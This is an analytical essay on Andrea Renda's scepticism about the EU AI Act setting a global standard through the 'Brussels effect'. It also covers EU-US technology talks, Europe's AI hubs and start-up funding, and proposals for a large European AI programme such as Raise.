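EU officials hoped that the AI Act would shape AI well beyond Europe. When the Council approved the Act in May 2024, it announced that the law "can set a global standard". In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) considers this phrase typical of how the EU sees itself. By then, Renda had been warning for more than two years against relying on the Act to have that influence. He wanted the EU to negotiate common rules with other governments and to build more AI of its own.

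### How EU rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's unilateral power to set rules for world markets. Bradford (2021) called the EU "a global hegemon" because of this power.

Renda's co-author Engler explains in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that the effect works through companies and governments. A company that sells in Europe and elsewhere may follow EU rules everywhere, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. It then has a reason to lobby other governments against rules that conflict with the EU's. The usual example is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which led many websites to adopt consent requests worldwide and inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

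The effect needs the EU to have a large market, capable regulators and strict rules. It also works only if companies can't easily move their business elsewhere or make a separate version of their products for Europe.

### "A preacher in the desert"

Renda set out his doubts in *Stop relying on the Brussels Effect*, an hour-long interview that the *Data Democratization* podcast released on 24 February 2022. Mostly AI, a company that sells synthetic data, runs the podcast. No press statement by Renda on the same point has turned up from the years of negotiation.

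Renda said that the Brussels effect "only happens when you are a preacher in the desert". He argued that the GDPR spread because no other big power had a similar law, so countries that wanted a model had only one. With AI, other powers and international organisations were already working on rules, so the EU had to trade concessions with them or agree to recognise each other's rules. He added that some countries had accepted EU law only in negotiations, to gain access to the EU market.

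*Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021), which Renda co-wrote, counted at least 60 countries with some kind of AI policy. But a policy can be no more than a plan to fund research, so the EU had far fewer than 60 rivals in making AI law.

Five days after the podcast, FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, published Renda's policy brief *Leveraging digital regulation for Strategic Autonomy* (2022). In it he accepted that the Brussels effect exists but called it exaggerated and likely to erode. He argued that the EU could keep a leading role only if it built coalitions and had its own "semi-open technology stack", meaning the layers of technology from networks and computers up to software.

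### Why the Act "stops halfway"

In the podcast, Renda praised the Act as the first comprehensive law of its kind. He also welcomed its bans on a few practices, which he said were added only two or three weeks before the Commission published the proposal. But he complained that the law "stops halfway" because it defined AI and sorted uses by risk without fully explaining how regulators would keep up with a changing technology.

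The proposal gave much of this work to a board with one member per country. Renda wanted an independent expert group to support the board, permanent cooperation with sector regulators, and a public forum like the AI Alliance, which had attracted thousands of participants since 2018. He also wanted regulators to classify systems by their safeguards, so a hiring tool might count as high-risk unless it came with, for example, a bias test and a way for recruiters to overrule it.

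The speed at which algorithms change was another problem. Google staff had told Renda in 2019 that the company made about 160 major updates a year to its search algorithm, so an inspector's report could soon be out of date. He wanted regulators to monitor systems continuously through secure data links, as some financial supervisors were trying to do.

Renda cared more about the institutions that would apply the Act than about its text. If he was right, a foreign government that copied the text would still face the harder task of building institutions to apply it.

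### Will the AI Act spread?

Zach Meyers argued in the Centre for European Reform's *In tech, the death of the Brussels effect is greatly exaggerated* (2023) that Europe was still too big a market to ignore. The EU takes about 30% of the world's services imports, and Meta and Apple earn 22% and 24% of their revenue in Europe. A manufacturer that dislikes EU rules can ship its goods elsewhere, but an online service that leaves Europe loses its European users without gaining others, since it can already serve the rest of the world.

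These figures explain why companies stay in Europe, but not why they would follow European rules elsewhere. Meyers himself gave examples of companies that didn't. After EU antitrust action, Microsoft made versions of Windows without its own media player or browser, but only for the EU. Meyers thought companies were less likely to make separate AI models for Europe, because models improve with more data and feedback. He was more worried in *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (Centre for European Reform, 2025). Apple had withheld new AI services from EU consumers, and the EU had passed over a hundred digital laws in recent years, often in a hurry. He still thought the Brussels effect was strong, but feared that bad laws would weaken it.

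Engler expected a limited effect, and his argument is more convincing because he looked at how companies build particular systems. LinkedIn is a single worldwide network, so it would struggle to change its job-matching algorithms only for Europe. But a recruitment firm that builds a separate CV tool for each country can follow the Act in Germany and skip the expensive parts, such as human oversight, in Brazil. Engler expected more influence over AI in products such as medical devices, because manufacturers prefer to make one version, though foreign companies and governments would help shape the technical standards. He expected notices that users are talking to a chatbot to spread to most websites but change little.

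He concluded that the EU shouldn't rush the law to set a global standard and should cooperate more with other democracies. His article doesn't cover the later duties on general-purpose models. Those duties may spread abroad more easily, since a developer has little reason to train a second large model just for Europe.

Almada and Radu worry about the effects of the Act spreading abroad. As Crum summarises their argument, the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with methods from product safety law, which don't suit the task. An inspector can test whether a lift's brakes work, but no similar test settles whether a hiring tool treats people fairly. Countries that copied the Act would copy this defect. Renda had made a related point in the podcast, saying that the Act was designed for a single system that harms a single person, so it could miss gradual harms such as political polarisation.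 A country can avoid the problem by adding its own laws on discrimination and other rights, but its lawmakers must first notice the gap.

Commentators also disagree about whether poorer countries benefit. Meyers thought these countries resented the EU's environmental laws more than its digital ones. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the export of digital rules "regulatory imperialism" and argues that it raises costs for local firms.

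In August 2025, Crum thought it was too early to measure the Act's influence but found the first signs discouraging. The statement adopted at the Paris AI summit that February covered many of the same issues as the Act without citing it, and the United States and Britain refused to sign. He expected countries to try different rules and learn from each other, with the EU as one participant among many. Renda had said something similar three years earlier.

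### Talks with the United States

The EU already had a forum for the kind of bargaining Renda wanted, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which first met in 2021. In the podcast he said each side had something to offer. American companies dominated most digital technology, but European ones held many of the essential patents for 5G mobile networks, where the US was "basically nowhere". He thought the EU had prepared badly, because the Commission had no proper think tank to work out what to ask for and offer.

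By 2023 Renda was directing the Trade and Technology Dialogue, an EU-funded project that supplied the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council with research and brought in companies and civil society. According to Ford's *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report* (2023), he moderated a panel on large AI models in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May. There Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the Commission, announced a joint code of conduct for AI companies.

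The code was meant to set voluntary standards on matters such as risk audits and transparency until laws took effect, and the two sides planned to present it to the G7 group of large economies, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct* (2023). Among the panellists, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the EU and the US to jointly fund AI standards and tests. Jonas Andrulis of the German developer Aleph Alpha wanted no more regulation than necessary. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, wanted civil society to have more say.

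Euractiv wrote a month later that Renda was taking part in the discussions on the code. Ford's report mentions him only as the moderator of the panel where Vestager announced the code, and includes none of his views. There is no evidence that he influenced the code's content.

The council achieved more on technical matters than on regulation. The US and EU drew up a list of 65 key AI terms. But in Tech Policy Press' *A recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council meeting*, when an interviewer suggested that the two sides didn't see eye to eye on AI, the journalist Mark Scott replied that this was "putting it very mildly". In December 2023 Meyers reported that the council had lost momentum and that the US had postponed its next meeting. In January 2025 he doubted that it would survive Donald Trump's second term. However, he saw broad agreement in the G7 that developers of powerful models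 should explain how they work and take steps to make them safe.

Cooperation thus depends on a willing partner, a weakness Renda didn't discuss in the podcast, whereas a law remains in force whoever wins an American election. The EU has since looked beyond the United States, and EUISS, the EU's security think tank, examined 199 EU digital initiatives around the world. These now include infrastructure and research as well as regulation, but EUISS found them fragmented. In *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*, Kamath and Teevan suggest that the EU develop shared standards with India, Brazil and Japan.

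### Europe's AI hubs

Renda's other answer was investment. In November 2023 he and the economist Pierre-Alexandre Balland argued that Europeans had already had to accept the values built into American and Chinese platforms, and that the same would happen with AI unless Europe developed its own. They wrote the paper for a Commission expert group to which both belonged. Balland and Renda compared funding for 822 leading AI start-ups and several years of patent applications:

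| | Share of start-up funding | Share of AI patents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 34% |
| China | 17% | 22% |
| EU | 6% | 11% |

The funding figures leave out companies that have gone public or been sold, so they don't include what Google or Microsoft spend on AI.

Individual cities did better. Leading start-ups in Paris received about as much funding as those in Boston and more than those in Seattle or Shenzhen. Four regions, around London, Paris, Eindhoven and Munich, produced over a quarter of Europe's AI patents. But inventors mostly worked with others in their own country. Inventors in the Paris region, for example, had closer links with Rhône-Alpes than with London.

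Balland and Renda wanted the EU to fund these hubs, connect them with each other and with local industries, and give smaller firms more data and skilled staff. They called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that several European countries built together.

The figures support funding the hubs more than connecting them. Balland and Renda attributed most of the gap with the US and China to Silicon Valley and Beijing, which suggests that Europe might do better by concentrating its money in one or two places. London, which Renda later called by far the leading hub, is also outside the EU.

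### One large initiative

In July 2024 Renda (2024), in *Towards a European large-scale initiative on artificial intelligence*, compared six proposals and argued that the EU could combine them. One was his own plan from 2019 for a broad digital programme. The others were:

- a central AI research organisation with a network of centres, at a cost of €100 billion over about five years
- an open-source European language model in three sizes, for €10 billion
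- a European institute to provide scientists with computing power, training and AI models
- a €10 billion fund for public digital infrastructure, such as open AI models and digital identities
- a programme for generative AI, covering models, computers, data and skills.

The combined programme would aim to give European science, industry and public services advanced and trustworthy AI by 2035. Renda put the cost at €100–120 billion over seven years, or about €14–17 billion a year. The annual cost is about three times the €5.5 billion that, according to figures he cites, private investors put into AI in the EU in 2023. National governments and foundations could pay part of it.

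He set ten conditions for the programme, including that it have measurable goals with deadlines, cover every stage from research to market, and offer practical guidance on complying with the law in each use. Its managers should also be free to back several approaches at once. The last condition was that it promote Europe's approach to AI abroad.

In 2019 Renda doubted that AI suited such a programme, because he saw "no single, easily specified set of milestones". His 2024 paper doesn't fully remove that doubt, because "trustworthy AI" is hard to measure and he left the main questions about costs, benefits and alternatives for others to answer. He also suggested that Europe could lead in reasoning, where he thought American researchers had lost interest, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months later.

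### Objections and what the EU has launched

Some governments already had reservations about this kind of plan. According to ECIPE's *The Impacts of EU Strategy Autonomy Policies*, when French and German leaders called for an "Airbus for artificial intelligence", smaller countries in northern and eastern Europe were more reluctant and stressed the benefits of trade and specialisation.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen nevertheless promised a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, in the month Renda's paper appeared. This led to Raise, a programme for AI in science, which the Commission launched on 3 November 2025. Science|Business (2025) reported that Raise had €107 million in research grants, and that another €600 million from the EU's research budget would go to "gigafactories", large clusters of AI chips. The grants equal about a thousandth of the lower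 figure in Renda's estimate, although Raise covers only science and the gigafactories have other funding. Many projects may not start until 2028 or 2029.

Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Science|Business that EU investments in AI were "perpetually 10-100 times too small". Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead Cairne, objected to the design as well. Cairne is the research network behind the €100 billion proposal, so they have an interest in the outcome. In Science|Business they wrote that CERN succeeded because a treaty gave it independence and stable funding, and because it brought scientists together in one place. Raise only links existing institutions. Renda's plan falls between CERN and Raise. He wanted a new body with its own powers and budget, but with research spread across Europe.

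### Renda's view once the Act was law

In August 2025 Renda still didn't expect the Act to spread by itself. He told Funcas that it was difficult to replicate elsewhere and that many countries had been giving up on regulating AI while the EU finished its law. He still wanted a large European AI programme, and said that the Commission had taken up the idea in its Competitiveness Compass, an economic strategy. The idea wasn't his alone, as researchers had been calling for a "CERN for AI" since 2017. According to Future is Blue, the podcast that carried the interview, he recommended the 2021 report on international cooperation and his own 2024 proposal to listeners.

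In 2022 Renda had described the United States as a partner that needed Europe's technology, but now he stressed that American companies provided over 80% of Europe's cloud services and about 95% of the AI models it used, which "wouldn't be a problem if the U.S. remained a friendly ally". His 2022 brief had also called for a "self-standing" technology stack. By 2025 he thought complete technological sovereignty was unachievable and wanted Europe to focus on its most critical dependencies.

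Renda called Trump "the best hope we have" for the Brussels effect, because American deregulation was making companies and investors look to the EU for stability. This fits his earlier theory that EU rules spread only when no other big power is regulating, since an American retreat would leave the EU regulating alone again.

But the US government was also attacking the EU's rules. Vice President JD Vance had criticised them in Paris in February 2025, and a new trade deal left open whether the US would demand changes, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Crum reported that American pressure, along with complaints from European companies and politicians, had led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. Other governments had little reason to copy the law while the EU was considering a pause.
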